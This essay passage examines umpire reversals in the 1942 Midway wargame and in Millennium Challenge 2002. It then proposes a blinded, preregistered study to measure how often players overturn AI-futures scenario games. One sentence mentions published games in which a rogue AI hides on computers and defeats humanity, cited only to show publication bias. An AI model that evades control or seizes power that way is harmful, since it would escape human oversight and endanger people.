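According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the player controlling the American forces sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. The umpire's dice gave nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*, and the *Kaga* reappeared in a game about the next campaign. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers.

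Much of this is uncertain, because no records of the game survive and the story comes from a book co-written by Fuchida Mitsuo, an airman who attended. Scholars have since found several errors in his accounts of the war, including a false claim to have been present at Japan's surrender. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a series of blog posts, points out that Fuchida's co-author was the umpire whom Ugaki overruled. It suggests the two may have wanted to shift blame for the defeat onto Ugaki.

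Ugaki also had a good reason to change the result. The attackers in the game were high-altitude bombers, and when real ones attacked the carriers at Midway, they hit nothing. Rubel thinks the umpires were right to correct an unlikely dice roll. He sees a worse failure elsewhere in the game. Somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway, and the planners seem to have ignored the question because their plan depended on surprise.

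*H-006-1*, a history from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, gives a more damning version, in which the player commanding the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did and the umpire ruled the move "impossible". The blog traces this version to a second-hand anecdote in a former Japanese officer's 1946 pamphlet and recommends discounting it. The blog also describes another set of games on 25 May in which the American carriers came out to fight. The Americans lost both carriers, while Japan lost one and had two damaged. There is no sign that anyone reversed this result, although such losses would have upset Japan's plans for the rest of the year.

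The nine hits weren't an overturn under the definition above, because they came from lucky dice and nobody played on to see whether Japan would have captured Midway without the two carriers. The ambush was a profitable deviation for the Americans, and it threatened the intended outcome. If the planners refused to play it out, a count of overturns from those four days would be zero because they had left out the move most likely to produce one.

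### Millennium Challenge 2002

The evidence is much better for Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 troops. It was set in 2007 and tested new ideas for fighting a quick war against a state that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reports that the head of the command running the exercise had promised "free play" and said Van Riper's side could win.

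The American side began with an ultimatum whose terms included surrender. Van Riper knew his government couldn't accept this and expected an attack, so he struck first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. In five or ten minutes he sank 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier.

The organisers refloated the fleet. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out a landing and were available for only 36 hours. For the landing, the organisers forbade Van Riper's side to shoot at the transport aircraft and made it put its air defences where the Americans could easily destroy them. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise. The American side then achieved most of its objectives, and officials announced that the exercise had validated every major concept.

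U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, called it "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date" in the final report. Zenko found an admission in the same report that the opposing side's freedom was eventually limited "to the point where the end state was scripted".

Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), describes how the organisers changed the score. They recorded only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, because the American side needed the rest to continue. A retired naval officer had judged the losses to be much higher. When technicians found a fault in how the simulation handled air-launched missiles, the officer removed all the hits from those missiles, which saved only one more ship. The organisers also let the American side fire 67 more anti-missile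 interceptors than it could have owned by 2007, even on an optimistic delivery schedule.

Van Riper was defending his own performance, and Zenko thinks popular accounts rely too heavily on him. The organisers couldn't easily send the waiting troops home, and after the restart the American side used what it had learned to fend off further attacks. A fair count would record the sinking of the fleet as one overturned outcome in one run. It would treat the restart as a new run, which stopped being a test once the organisers began to dictate the opposing side's moves. The official verdict, however, was that the American concepts had succeeded.

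A researcher requested Van Riper's report in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

### Reversals lower the rate and publicity raises it

Organisers can lower the reported rate by reversing results, as they did in Millennium Challenge. If players overturn a scenario in 30 of 100 runs and the organisers reverse ten of those results, the reported rate will be 20%. Organisers can also lower the rate by forbidding moves in advance, which is harder to detect because it leaves no reversed result.

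Selective publication has the opposite effect and raises the published rate. People are more likely to write up a game in which a rogue AI hides on a few computers and defeats humanity than one in which inspectors visit data centres for eight turns and find nothing, because the first makes a better story. Suppose that people write up 90% of the overturned runs and 20% of the others. If 30 out of 100 runs are overturned, they publish 27 overturns and 14 survivals, so the published rate is 66% instead of 30%.

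If organisers also reverse ten of the 30 overturns, the published record has 18 overturns and 16 survivals, an overturn rate of 53%. Readers can't recover the true 30% from this without knowing how many results the organisers reversed and how many games nobody wrote up. The military examples have the same selection problem. Historians retell Midway and Millennium Challenge because the reversals were scandalous, so these cases can't show how common reversals are.

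### A study that would measure the rate

Before any games, the scenario's authors would give an outside organisation a short statement of the intended outcome. For *Plan A*, it might read, "On 1 January 2040, both governments still comply with the deal and nobody has built superintelligence." They would also register the start date, the number of games and the rules for excluding a player who abandons a role. The organisers would publish the result of every game, including uneventful ones.

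The study also needs a stable control scenario, to show how many failures the format itself produces. This could be a treaty with penalties so large and inspections so reliable that no actor could expect to gain from cheating under any plausible payoffs. It should have the same number of actors and turns as the scenario being tested.

Independent groups could run the games. The AI Futures Project invites outsiders on its website to apply to run its exercise, and Sentient Futures has already run it. Ten groups, each with its own facilitator, could play each scenario four times, with new players for each game. Nobody who wrote the scenario would facilitate a game, and the facilitators wouldn't know which scenario was the control.

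Facilitators could still correct mistakes, but they would have to record the original ruling, why they changed it and every move they forbade. Scorers could then accept a correction like the one to the bombers at Midway and still count the sinking of the fleet in Millennium Challenge as an overturn.

Two scorers would read an account of each game with the scenario's title removed and the names changed. Each would independently choose from a list the ending that best matched the game, without being told which ending the authors intended. A third scorer would settle disagreements. An expert might still recognise a famous scenario, for example by spotting Agent-4 under another name.

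If the overturn rate is near 50%, estimating it to within 20 percentage points takes about 24 independent games. With four games per group and a ρ of 0.2, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to about 38, so the proposed 40 games would be enough. Including the control, the study would need 80 games. With ten players and four hours per game, that is 800 people and 3,200 person-hours. Estimating the rate to within 10 points would take about 154 games of each scenario.

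Suppose players overturned the tested scenario in 28 of 40 games (70%) and the control in 12 of 40 (30%). The difference would be 40 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 15 to 65, which would be good evidence that the tested scenario is less stable than the control. The range might be narrower in practice, because each facilitator runs both scenarios and a harsh facilitator would raise both rates.

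Rubel would object to drawing any such conclusions from these games. He argues that umpires who decide results by judgement may work backwards from a result that the sponsors need, so their games cannot show "who would win". The control answers part of this objection, because steering that affects both scenarios equally doesn't change the difference between them. But the control wouldn't help if facilitators guessed which scenario it was and protected it. Organisers could check for this by asking each facilitator, after the last game, which scenario they thought was the control.
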